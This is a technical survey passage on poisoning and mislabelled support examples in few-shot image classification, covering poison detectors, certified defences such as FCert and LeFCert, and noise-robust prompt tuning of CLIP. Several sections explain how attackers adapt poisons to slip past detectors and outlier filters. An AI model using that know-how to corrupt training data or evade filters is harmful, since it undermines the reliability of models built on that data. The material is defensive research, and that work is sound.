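Whether a detector works can depend on the encoder. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-text training data, caught all the poison from one attack with one version of CLIP and 1% with another. Against a second attack, it caught 0% with the first version and 99.58% with the second. Against a third, it caught all the poison with each of two encoders, but flagged 49.9% of the clean data with one and 7.4% with the other. Tan and colleagues' results are for networks with four to twelve layers, and may therefore not carry over to CLIP or DINOv2.

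How well detection works also depends on the attack. *RPP* (2026) tested spectral signatures, a widely used detection method. The method caught 93.1% of images with a simple visible trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Against Narcissus, which uses an optimised trigger on correctly labelled images, it caught 12.1% at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

### An attacker who knows the detector

An attacker can include the detector in the optimisation. For Tan and colleagues' method, this means looking for changes $\delta$ to the jackal images that solve

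$$\max_\delta\;L(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\delta)<T$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error on jackal queries. A pattern that survives the filter would keep $U$ low, because the auxiliary images would stay in the wrong place along with the query. Broad, smooth changes are likely to survive a median filter, though the limit on pixel changes may leave too little room for them to do much damage.

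In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that attackers can evade outlier filters in ordinary training by adapting to them. The existing attacks they tested all failed against five common filters. They designed new attacks that treat the filters as constraints or place poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters.

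Han and colleagues argue that SAGE is harder to evade when the attacker does not know which examples the expert has verified. But they acknowledge that more varied poisons could escape detection by looking less like the confirmed ones, and they leave such attacks to future work. Tan and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the classifier but did not test one who tries to evade the detector, so their high AUROC scores apply only to attackers who ignore it.

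## Can it be proved that a few bad examples will not change a prediction?

An attacker who studies a detector can look for a way around it. A certified defence comes with a proof that altering up to $T$ support examples cannot change the prediction, even if the attack is new. $T$ is usually small, and the proof normally applies to one query at a time.

Let $h(S,x)$ be the label that a classifier built from support set $S$ gives to query $x$. Let $B(S,T)$ contain every support set that an attacker can make from $S$ by altering at most $T$ examples. Altering an example can mean replacing its image, its label or both, but every class keeps K examples. The certified poisoning size of a prediction is the largest $T$ for which the prediction provably stays the same:

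$$T^*(x)=\max\{T:\ h(S',x)=h(S,x)\ \text{for every } S'\in B(S,T)\}$$

Certified accuracy at $T$ is the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly and that have a $T^*$ of at least $T$. Suppose the wildlife classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and that 70 of those 90 have a $T^*$ of at least 1 and 40 have a $T^*$ of at least 2. Its certified accuracy is then 90% at $T=0$, 70% at $T=1$ and 40% at $T=2$. No attack within a budget of $T$ can push accuracy below the figure for that $T$, though many real attacks will do less damage.

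A user can also compute a certificate from a support set that may already contain bad examples. If the received set gives $T^*=2$, replacing up to two of its images would not change the prediction. So if at most two images are bad, the clean set would have given the same prediction, and the user doesn't need to know which images are bad. However, published certified accuracies are computed from clean sets, and poisoning can lower the certificates a user computes.

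### Why voting works poorly with 25 examples

The best-known certified defences for large training sets rely on voting. Each of many voters gives the query a label, and the most common label wins. If the winner has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up has $s_b$, a corrupted voter can narrow the gap by two, by switching from one to the other. The winner is therefore safe if the number of corrupted voters is at most

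$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

A wide gap requires many voters, each with enough data to be right, and a large training set can supply both. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a method, DPA, that splits the training set into separate groups and trains one classifier on each. On MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, DPA certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, it certified at least half against nine such changes.

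A 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 images. Splitting them into five groups of about five makes each voter roughly a one-shot classifier, and often a worse one. If the split is random, a given group has no jackal about a third of the time, and its classifier cannot recognise jackals. Only 14% of groups contain all five animals.

Even a unanimous vote gives little protection. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a group by its content, so altering an image can move it from one group to another and corrupt two voters. Five unanimous voters are then guaranteed to withstand only one altered image. Assigning images by their position in the list limits the damage to one voter per altered image and raises the guarantee to two altered images.

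Bagging gives each voter a random sample of the training set, so the samples overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, certified 91.1% accuracy on MNIST with 100 altered training images. Suppose each voter draws five of the 25 support images, with repeats allowed. If $r$ images are altered, the share of voters that draw at least one of them is

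$$1-\left(1-\frac{r}{25}\right)^5$$

With one altered image, 18% of the samples contain it; with two, 34% contain at least one of them. In the worst case, the votes from all these samples switch to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between the two labels by 37 or 68 percentage points. But a third of the samples contain no image of the query's class, which limits the correct label to 67% of the votes. The gap is largest, at 59 points, when the remaining votes are spread evenly over the other four classes. Bagging can therefore certify a prediction against at most one altered image.

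Support examples can also vote directly. In k-nearest neighbours, the $k$ support examples closest to the query vote with their labels. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that one altered example then corrupts only one vote. With $k=5$, a unanimous vote can withstand two altered examples, and a four-to-one vote can withstand one.

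These numbers apply when the attacker's budget is shared across the whole support set. If the attacker can alter one image in every class, nearest neighbours can fail even when the original vote for "jackal" was unanimous. The attacker alters one image in each of the other four classes so that its embedding nearly matches the query's. These four images replace four of the five jackals among the nearest neighbours, leaving each class with one vote.

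Theory suggests that no method can fully escape this scarcity. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can withstand changes to more than about $1/n$ of the training set, because a random draw of $n$ examples would then contain about one bad example on average. They prove the conjecture for several idealised tasks, including one with a perfect encoder, where the learner only has to match names to clusters of images. In that task, $n$ grows in proportion to the number of classes, so the tolerable number of bad examples is proportional to K, as in the majority limit.

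If the conjecture holds, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor, provided its voters learn from as few examples as possible. That is encouraging for a training set of 50,000 images, but with only 25, a constant factor can mean withstanding no altered examples instead of two.

### Trimming the distances

DPA and bagging work with any kind of classifier, so their proofs must assume that a single altered image can make a voter give any answer. Wang, Zou and Jia's FCert, the first certified defence designed for few-shot classification, gets stronger guarantees by using a fixed classification rule and the distances between embeddings.

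For each class $c$, FCert computes the distance from the query's embedding to each of the K support embeddings and sorts these distances from smallest to largest, $d_1^c\le\dots\le d_K^c$. It drops the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest and averages the rest:

$$R^c=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c$$

The query gets the label of the class with the smallest $R^c$. Dropping the largest distances removes outliers, and dropping the smallest removes images that an attacker has placed next to the query, as in feature collision. The user can choose any $K'$ up to $\lfloor (K-1)/2\rfloor$. Wang and colleagues use this maximum by default, which leaves one distance if K is odd and two if K is even, so $R^c$ is the median distance.

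Distances to a single query are numbers, so they can be sorted, unlike the points that the spatial median works on. This makes exact bounds easy to derive.

Suppose an attacker alters $T$ examples of a class, with $T\le K'$, and let $e_1\le\dots\le e_K$ be the sorted distances afterwards. Among the $i+T$ smallest original distances, at least $i$ are unaltered, so the $i$-th smallest new distance cannot exceed $d_{i+T}$. In the other direction, at most $i-1$ new distances can lie below $d_{i-T}$, namely the $i-T-1$ original ones that come before it and the $T$ altered ones. So for every position that survives the trimming,

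$$d_{i-T}\le e_i\le d_{i+T}$$

Averaging over these positions gives a lower and an upper bound on the class's score:

$$\underline{R}^c(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_{i-T}^c,\qquad \overline{R}^c(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_{i+T}^c$$

The attacker can shift the window of averaged distances by at most $T$ places. If $T$ is larger than $K'$, an altered distance can remain after trimming, and the score has no upper limit unless the distance measure has one.

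Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class. If the attacker may alter $T$ examples in every class, the prediction is safe when the predicted class's highest possible score is still below every rival's lowest possible score:

$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(T)<\min_{c\ne\hat y}\underline{R}^c(T)$$

If the attacker has only $T$ alterations for the whole support set, the best plan is to spend them on the predicted class and one rival, because only one rival has to win. The condition must then hold for every way of dividing the budget between the two:

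$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(t)<\underline{R}^c(T-t)\quad\text{for every rival } c \text{ and every } t=0,\dots,T$$

The certified poisoning size is the largest $T$, up to $K'$, that meets the condition.

### A worked example

Suppose the classifier predicts "jackal" for a query whose distances to the five jackal photographs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows the bounds for two possible sets of distances to the five foxes, with the other animals too far away to matter. The attacker may alter $T$ photographs in every class.

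| Distances to the foxes | $K'$ | $T$ | Highest jackal score | Lowest fox score | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |

In the first row, the jackal score without an attack is 3, the average of 2, 3 and 4. The most harmful change is to replace the nearest jackal photograph with one at distance 5 or more, which raises the score to 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5. For the foxes, the attacker moves the furthest photograph close to the query, which lowers the score from 8 to 7, the average of 6, 7 and 8.

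The second row uses the median. An attacker who alters two photographs per class can raise the jackal median to 5 and lower the fox median to 6. In general, a five-shot prediction withstands two alterations in every class only if the query is closer to all five photographs of the predicted class than to any other photograph in the support set. The condition is demanding, but it protects against up to ten altered images out of 25.

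In the third row the two bounds are equal, so the attacker can force a tie and FCert gives no certificate. The prediction would be safe if the attacker could alter only one photograph in the whole support set. Altering a jackal photograph would raise the jackal score to 4, still below the fox score of 5, and altering a fox photograph would lower the fox score to 4, still above the jackal score of 3.

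FCert's certificates are tight, meaning no proof could give a larger $T^*$ for the same classification rule. Wang and colleagues show this by constructing an attack that changes the prediction or forces a tie with $T^*+1$ alterations. Their attack on the predicted class needs no optimisation. It replaces closer support images with copies of that class's furthest one, so in the example the attacker would duplicate the fifth jackal photograph. The tightness result applies only to FCert, and a different classifier might withstand more alterations on the same support set.

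### How many predictions FCert can certify

Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and DINOv2 on bird photographs, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet, using tasks with 5, 10 or 15 classes and the same number of examples per class. With both encoders, FCert had higher certified accuracy than DPA, bagging and nearest neighbours. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as prototypical networks and linear probing.

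FCert's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy that prototypical networks and linear probing achieved under the extended feature-collision attack. This comparison favours the undefended classifiers, because a stronger attack could lower their accuracy further, whereas no attack within the budget can lower FCert's accuracy below the certified figure.

With 20 batches of five queries, each five-way result is based on only 100 predictions. If the true accuracy is 90%, chance alone can easily produce a measured accuracy from 84% to 96%. The uncertainty is probably larger, since the five queries in a batch share a support set.

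*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* also compares these methods on 5-way 10-shot tasks, using CLIP and a budget shared by the whole support set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Collection | Altered images, out of 50 | Nearest neighbours | DPA | FCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 76 | 86 | 84 |
| CIFAR-FS | 3 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
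| tieredImageNet | 0 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 76 | 82 | 88 |
| tieredImageNet | 3 | 56 | 66 | 70 |
| Bird photographs | 0 | 86 | 94 | 96 |
| Bird photographs | 1 | 78 | 92 | 88 |
| Bird photographs | 3 | 46 | 66 | 66 |

FCert's lead over DPA is much less consistent here. Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so a four-point difference is two queries. The type of attack budget also favours voting. Three alterations in total can corrupt at most three of DPA's ten voters (the experiment seems to count one voter per altered image), whereas three in every class could corrupt all ten.

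With five altered images, none of the three methods certified any predictions. All five could be in the same folder of ten images, where the unaltered ones would no longer form a majority.

A small $K'$ also limits how many altered images FCert can withstand. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15-way 15-shot bird tasks with $K'=5$. Its accuracy was 98.0% without an attack, 94.0% when an attacker altered four images in every class, 53.6% with six altered images per class and zero with eight. These figures measure accuracy under one particular attack and are not certified, but they show how quickly the protection disappears once $T$ exceeds $K'$. In their other tests, a larger $K'$ raised certified accuracy and barely affected accuracy on clean support sets.

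FCert takes very little computation. With CLIP, it needed about 8 milliseconds per query, roughly the same as a prototypical network, while bagging with 1,000 voters needed almost 300. FCert requires only embeddings, so it also works with encoders offered as an online service. Wang and colleagues used text encoders from Google and OpenAI to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and FCert again outperformed the other methods.

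### Adding the class name

FCert does not use the class names, but CLIP can turn the phrase "a photo of a jackal" into an embedding that can be compared with image embeddings. Poisoned photographs cannot change this text embedding. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* uses such text embeddings in a method called LeFCert.

Let $t_c$ be the text embedding for class $c$. LeFCert sorts two lists of distances for each class: the distances $p_i^c$ from the query to the support images, and the distances $q_i^c$ from the support images to $t_c$. It trims both lists as FCert does and combines them:

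$$R^c=\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'}p_i^c+\frac{\lambda}{K-2K'}\left(\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'}q_i^c\right)d\big(f(x),t_c\big)$$

Here $d(f(x),t_c)$ is the distance from the query to the class name, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the text. With $\lambda=0$, the method reduces to FCert. The second term is small if both the class's photographs and the query match the class name.

The researchers say they want to give the text more influence when the photographs match the name. Their first version of the score, which uses similarities, does this. The version they use for the certificate uses distances instead, and it puts more weight on the query's distance to the name as the photographs match the name less well. This differs from their stated aim, though it may still be useful because it penalises a class whose photographs don't fit its name.

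An attacker who alters $T$ images of a class can shift both windows by up to $T$ places, so the bounds and the condition for a certificate have the same form as in FCert. LeFCert's proof bounds the two sums separately, but the images closest to the query are not necessarily the ones closest to the name, so an attacker may be unable to reach both limits with the same $T$ images. The certificates are therefore valid but may understate how many altered images a prediction can withstand.

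The text increased certified accuracy. In the 10-shot tests above, LeFCert reached 98% on clean support sets from CIFAR-FS, compared with 88% for FCert. With three altered images, its certified accuracy was 92% on tieredImageNet and 84% on the bird photographs, compared with 70% and 66% for FCert. The gap on tieredImageNet was similar (85% and 64%) in a separate test with 100 queries per class, though all the queries shared a single support set.

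Text also helped in classifying scientific papers linked by citations. With three altered examples, certified accuracy on one such collection was 49% for LeFCert and 19% for FCert. Both are much lower than for photographs, partly because the classifiers were much less accurate even without an attack (65% and 53%).

LeFCert, too, certified nothing on the photographs when the attacker could alter five images, even though the text embeddings remained intact. This is probably because the score multiplies the query's distance to the class name by a factor that depends on the photographs. An attacker who controls half of a class's photographs can make this factor large for the correct class. A classifier that used only the class names would be immune to any number of altered photographs. The experiments do not include such a classifier, so we cannot tell how much of LeFCert's accuracy comes from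 the support set.

### Faint changes

The guarantees of FCert and LeFCert cover an attacker who can replace an image with anything. If the attacker can make only faint changes, the classifier might withstand more altered images, provided there is a limit on how far a faint change can move an embedding. Randomised smoothing provides such a limit, but adversarial training does not.

A smoothed encoder takes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and averages their embeddings. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved a bound for encoders whose embeddings have length 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed encoder $f_s$ satisfies

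$$\|f_s(x)-f_s(x')\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\|x-x'\|$$

LeFCert-L, a variant of LeFCert, uses this bound to certify few-shot classifiers against altered support images. It assumes that the attacker alters $T$ images, with $\|x-x'\|$ at most 0.1 for each. With $\sigma=1$, altering an image can then change a distance by at most 0.08. The method tries every choice of $T$ images in a class to find the worst case.

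Noise this strong makes images hard to recognise. On clean support sets from tieredImageNet, LeFCert-L reached only 84% accuracy, compared with 98% for LeFCert. Another version, LeFCert-LD, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the encoder processes the image, which raised accuracy to 96%. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent on tieredImageNet.

| Altered images, out of 50 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
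|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert, any change | 96 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LeFCert-L, faint changes | 66 | 42 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| LeFCert-LD, faint changes | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 | 28 |

The last two rows assume a much weaker attacker than the first, so they don't show greater robustness. With up to three altered images, LeFCert certifies more predictions against arbitrary changes, including faint ones, than smoothing does against faint changes alone. Smoothing is useful only when the attacker can alter more images than trimming can handle.

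The permitted changes are also very small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values. If these range from 0 to 1 and a change with a total length of 0.1 is spread evenly over them, each value changes by less than a tenth of one level out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels, the limit in the MetaAttacker and backdoor tests, gives a total length of about 12, so the certificates do not cover the faint attacks in those tests.

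LeFCert-LD also takes far more computation. It needed just over an hour for a test on tieredImageNet that LeFCert finished in 5.5 seconds. Both smoothed versions estimate the average embedding from 1,000 noisy copies, so their guarantees hold only with high probability.

### One budget for many queries

An attacker poisons a support set once, so the same alterations have to work against all the queries. Certified accuracy normally treats each query separately, as if the attacker could choose new images to alter each time.

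Suppose an attacker who can make three changes to the training data can change the prediction for either of two queries, but not both. Certifying each prediction separately gives a certified accuracy of zero, although at least one of the two will always stay the same. Jia, Liu and colleagues instead certified predictions jointly for a relative of k-nearest neighbours in which all training examples within a fixed distance of the query vote. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies joint certification to bagging by computing the largest number of predictions that an attacker can change at once.

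LeFCert-C does the same for few-shot tasks. It lists every way to divide the $T$ alterations among the classes, counts the queries whose predictions might change under each division, and takes the worst case. With five classes and four alterations there are only 126 divisions, so the search is quick. The table compares certified accuracy in per cent on 10-shot tasks with four altered images and 100 queries per class.

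| Collection | FCert | LeFCert, separate certificates | LeFCert-C, joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 37 | 90 | 94 |
| tieredImageNet | 49 | 71 | 85 |

The classifier is the same in the last two columns, so the gain comes entirely from a more realistic calculation of what the attacker can do. However, a joint certificate guarantees only how many predictions will survive, not which ones. It suits a survey estimating the number of jackals in a region, but a doctor relying on the label of one particular scan still needs a separate certificate for that scan.

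### What a certificate leaves out

The majority limit applies to these certificates too. In one-shot and two-shot tasks, the largest permitted $K'$ is zero, so FCert and LeFCert trim nothing and give no protection. FCert also cannot certify a prediction when most of the examples in even one class are poisoned, because the altered distances then determine the median.

The certificates also assume that a trusted party trained the encoder and that nobody has tampered with its weights. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can poison the web data used for pretraining and so control the embeddings of a few chosen images. If an attacker has made the encoder embed a particular wolf photograph among the foxes, it may be closer to all five fox photographs than to any other image. FCert will then certify the label "fox" against two alterations in every class.

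A certificate applies to the query as the classifier receives it, so it offers no protection if an attacker changes the query's embedding. Certificates therefore don't cover the backdoor on whole support sets, both because it alters the query and because it alters every support image.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the encoder represents an unusual jackal much like a fox, the wrong label "fox" can have a $T^*$ of 2, just as a correct label can. Certified accuracy excludes such errors, but computing it requires true labels, which researchers have for their test images. The wildlife survey doesn't have them for its new photographs, so it can compute $T^*$ for each one but not the certified accuracy.

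For the same reason, certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy on clean data. Karania and Maul's frozen encoder labelled about 39% of skin-lesion photographs correctly in five-way tasks, so its certified accuracy on those tasks could not exceed about 39%. The high figures for CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet come from everyday objects and animals, which modern encoders separate well. In medicine and other fields where labelled examples are scarce and errors can do serious harm, the classes often lie closer together, and many correct predictions may have a certified poisoning size of zero.

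## Do vision-language models make learning from mislabelled examples safer?

Class names give a classifier built on CLIP some evidence that does not come from the support set, because CLIP can compare every photograph in the jackal folder with the phrase "a photo of a jackal". If $v$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $t_c$ is the embedding of the phrase for class $c$, the probability of that class is

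$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\cos(v,t_{c'})/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learned in pretraining, about 0.01. Using this formula alone, with no support examples, is called zero-shot classification.

Suppose the jackal folder contains four jackals and a fox. Averaging the five embeddings includes the fox in the result without identifying which photograph is wrong, but comparing each photograph with the class names can identify it. If each real jackal has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a jackal" and 0.24 to "a photo of a fox", and the fox has similarities of 0.23 and 0.28, then, ignoring the other animals, the formula gives each real jackal a 95% probability of being a jackal and the fox less than 1%.

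The fox's score does not depend on the other four photographs, so it would be the same if three of the five were foxes or if the fox were the only photograph in the folder. The majority limit therefore does not apply to this evidence, and even a one-shot learner can use it.

### Prompt tuning

The usual way to adapt CLIP with a few examples is prompt tuning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with a sequence of learned vectors, typically 16, that all classes share. The class names stay in place and both encoders stay frozen.

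Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that prompt tuning tolerates wrong labels much better than other ways of adapting CLIP (*Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*). They used 16 examples per class and gave up to half of them random wrong labels. On OxfordPets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, prompt tuning scored 73.1% with half the labels wrong, compared with 44.2% for a linear classifier that started from the class-name embeddings and 41.2% for fine-tuning the whole text encoder.

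Wu and colleagues traced the difference to the text encoder and class names, which prompt tuning leaves unchanged. The encoder preserves the relations between classes that CLIP learned in pretraining, and the class names tie each class to its meaning. When they let training change the class names too, accuracy fell to 50.5%. They also found that mislabelled images had less influence on the updates, relative to correctly labelled ones, in prompt tuning than in linear probing.

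These comparisons omit the important alternative of ignoring the examples and using the model zero-shot. The next table shows accuracy (in %) for zero-shot classification and prompt tuning, using Wu and colleagues' figures for the same small version of CLIP.

| Collection | Zero-shot | 0% wrong labels | 12.5% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 85.8 | 87.9 | 84.6 | 73.1 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 86.3 | 90.7 | 82.5 | 70.1 |
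| Food101 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| ImageNet | 58.2 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 61.5 | 73.1 | 68.7 | 60.9 |
| Flowers102 | 66.1 | 92.6 | 86.9 | 71.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 42.3 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 46.2 |
| Aircraft models | 17.3 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 19.1 |

Using the examples was worse than using none on pets, objects and food when only two labels in 16 were wrong, but on flowers and textures the examples still helped when half the labels were wrong.

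The tolerance may also depend on stopping training early. Wu and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the data. *TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 passes, following the set-up of *NLPrompt* (2024). It reports only 47.0% accuracy for ordinary prompt tuning on OxfordPets with half the labels wrong, a figure taken from *NLPrompt*.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, attribute the damage to the usual loss, under which a fox labelled "jackal" pulls hardest on the class scores when CLIP is certain that it is a fox. A common remedy, which Wu and colleagues also tried, is generalised cross-entropy:

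$$\frac{1-P(y\mid x)^q}{q}$$

This loss multiplies the gradient each example would have under the usual loss by $P(y\mid x)^q$. With the paper's setting of $q=0.7$, an example whose label has a probability of 1% keeps only 4% of its gradient.

### CRoF: weighing the label against the name

Changing the loss makes an implausible label matter less, but does not put a better one in its place. Deng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *CRoF*, do this by spreading each image's label over several candidates. Their method has three steps:

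1. ChatGPT writes five descriptions of each class, with instructions to make similar classes easier to tell apart. CRoF combines their embeddings with those of descriptions from an earlier method.
2. A small add-on network of two layers adjusts the image embeddings. The result is 80% original embedding and 20% adjustment, which limits how much of CLIP's knowledge training can overwrite.
3. For each training image, CRoF ranks the classes by similarity to the image and gives weights to the top three.

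If the given label ranks first, CRoF gives it all the weight. If it ranks second, it starts with a weight of 0.8, the top class with 0.16 and the third with 0.04. If it ranks below third, CRoF discards it and gives 0.8 to the top class. CRoF then multiplies each weight by $\exp(\cos/\tau)$ and rescales the weights to sum to one.

That last multiplication has a large effect. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the fox in the example above matches "fox" $e^5\approx148$ times as well as "jackal", and the label "jackal" ends up with about 3% of the weight. If the two similarities differed by only 0.005, the label would keep about 75%. The weights are equal at a difference of about 0.016, so CRoF favours the label when the difference is smaller than that and the better-matching class name when it is larger.

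Deng and colleagues tested CRoF with five and ten examples per class and up to 80% wrong labels. The table gives accuracy (%) with ten examples per class and paired swaps, in which all the mislabelled examples from a class carry the label of the same other class.

| Collection and method | Zero-shot | 0% wrong | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, add-on network alone | 61.4 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 55.6 |
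| UCF101, with CRoF | 61.4 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| Caltech101, add-on network alone | 85.9 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 77.8 |
| Caltech101, with CRoF | 85.9 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 84.1 |

CRoF makes little difference up to 40% and helps substantially beyond that. At 80%, it is still worse than using no examples.

Part of CRoF's benefit comes from its new descriptions rather than from handling wrong labels. In a test on UCF101 with five examples per class and 40% wrong labels, the descriptions alone raised accuracy from 61.6% to 65.0%, and the complete method reached 67.6%. CRoF also scored 96.1% on miniImageNet with 20% wrong labels, compared with 65.1% for TraNFS, even though CRoF's test had 20 classes instead of five. But CRoF uses CLIP, a far stronger encoder than TraNFS's four-layer network, and Deng and colleagues do not report CLIP's accuracy on those 20 classes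 without any examples.

### Matching prompts to parts of an image

CRoF compares the whole image with each class name, so a jackal in a large field of grass may match its name poorly. NA-MVP, which Niu and Xue (2026), in *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment*, proposed, compares separate regions instead. (DETA++ also weights regions, but by their similarity to other support images.)

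For each class, NA-MVP learns four "clean" prompts and four "noise-aware" ones, each ending in the class name. Training pulls an image towards the clean prompts of its label and the noise-aware prompts of the other classes, and pushes it away from the noise-aware prompts of its label. The noise-aware prompts for "jackal" therefore come to mean roughly "not a jackal".

The next step is to match regions to prompts. Let $C_{lm}$ be one minus the cosine similarity between region $l$ and prompt $m$, and let $T_{lm}$ be the amount of region $l$ that the method assigns to prompt $m$. NA-MVP looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost,

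$$d=\min_T \sum_{l,m} C_{lm}T_{lm}$$

The method uses unbalanced optimal transport, in which every prompt must receive its full share but part of the image may be left unassigned. Grass matches every jackal prompt poorly, so the best overall assignment tends to leave it out.

The similarity of an image to a set of prompts is $1-d$. Call it $s^c$ for the clean prompts of the image's given label and $s^n$ for the noise-aware ones. NA-MVP accepts the label if its probability, computed from the clean prompts of all classes, exceeds

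$$\phi=\frac{\exp(s^n/\tau)}{\exp(s^c/\tau)+\exp(s^n/\tau)}$$

The threshold differs from image to image. A photo of an unusual jackal with a probability of 0.4 passes if its threshold is 0.3, whereas a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would reject it. The idea builds on *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which the method learns one positive and one negative prompt per class and keeps a label if the image is closer to the positive prompt.

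After some initial training, NA-MVP replaces the labels it has rejected. It matches all the training images to all the classes at once, giving each class an equal share. This rule suits the benchmark, which takes 16 images of each class before changing any labels. In the wildlife task, if all five photographs in the jackal folder were foxes, the support set would contain ten foxes and no jackals, but the rule would still favour labelling some of the foxes as jackals.

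Niu and Xue tested each part on textures, with generalised cross-entropy throughout the early training. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Version | 25% wrong labels | 50% wrong | 75% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per class | 59.8 | 50.7 | 33.7 |
| Four clean and four noise-aware prompts | 62.7 | 55.1 | 37.6 |
| With matching of regions | 62.5 | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| With all labels replaced | 59.6 | 54.8 | 45.8 |
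| With only rejected labels replaced | 63.1 | 58.5 | 48.6 |

Replacing every label lowers the score by three points when most labels are correct, so the threshold is essential. Leaving parts of the image unassigned matters less. With half the labels wrong, partial matching scored 57.7%, compared with 56.8% for a version that assigned every region.

### What the examples add

The newest method treats a given label as a clue to the true one. Geng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Model the Annotation, Not the Noise*, estimate the chance that a labeller would write label $j$ for an image whose true class is $k$, and combine it with the classifier's own probability $p_k$ by Bayes' rule:

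$$P(\text{true class }k\mid\text{label }j)=\frac{p_k\,T_{kj}}{\sum_c p_c\,T_{cj}}$$

Here $T_{kj}$ is the chance of that labelling. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph labelled "jackal" a 90% chance of being a fox and a 10% chance of being a jackal. If labellers call 10% of foxes jackals and label 90% of jackals correctly, the two animals are equally likely once the label is taken into account. If labellers get 30% of each animal wrong, the chance of a fox is 79%. The SACP method estimates these rates from the similarity of the class names and from each image, without any clean labels.

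The table below compares NA-MVP and SACP with two classifiers that use no human labels. All results use the same type of CLIP encoder. NA-MVP and SACP each had 16 examples per class, half of them mislabelled. For the "unlabelled photographs" column, Wu and colleagues had CLIP label training photographs and then tuned its prompts on a random selection of them. "Patterned" errors are paired swaps.

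| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Unlabelled photographs | NA-MVP, random errors | NA-MVP, patterned | SACP, patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| DTD | 42.3 | 46.7 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 56.6 |
| UCF101 | 61.5 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| Caltech101 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| OxfordPets | 85.8 | 87.7 | 88.1 | 79.3 | 89.5 |

Labels clearly help with flowers and textures even when half of them are wrong. On pets, such labels add less than half a point to what CLIP achieves with unlabelled photographs if the errors are random. If the errors follow a pattern, NA-MVP does worse with the labels than it would without them. SACP's largest improvement over NA-MVP, ten points on pets, mostly makes up for this loss.

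Patterned errors are harder to handle when they affect three quarters of the labels, because a single wrong class then outnumbers the right one by three to one. Shao and colleagues report that their method reaches 66.6% accuracy on flowers at that level, compared with 55.3% for *NLPrompt*. Zero-shot CLIP scores 66.1%.

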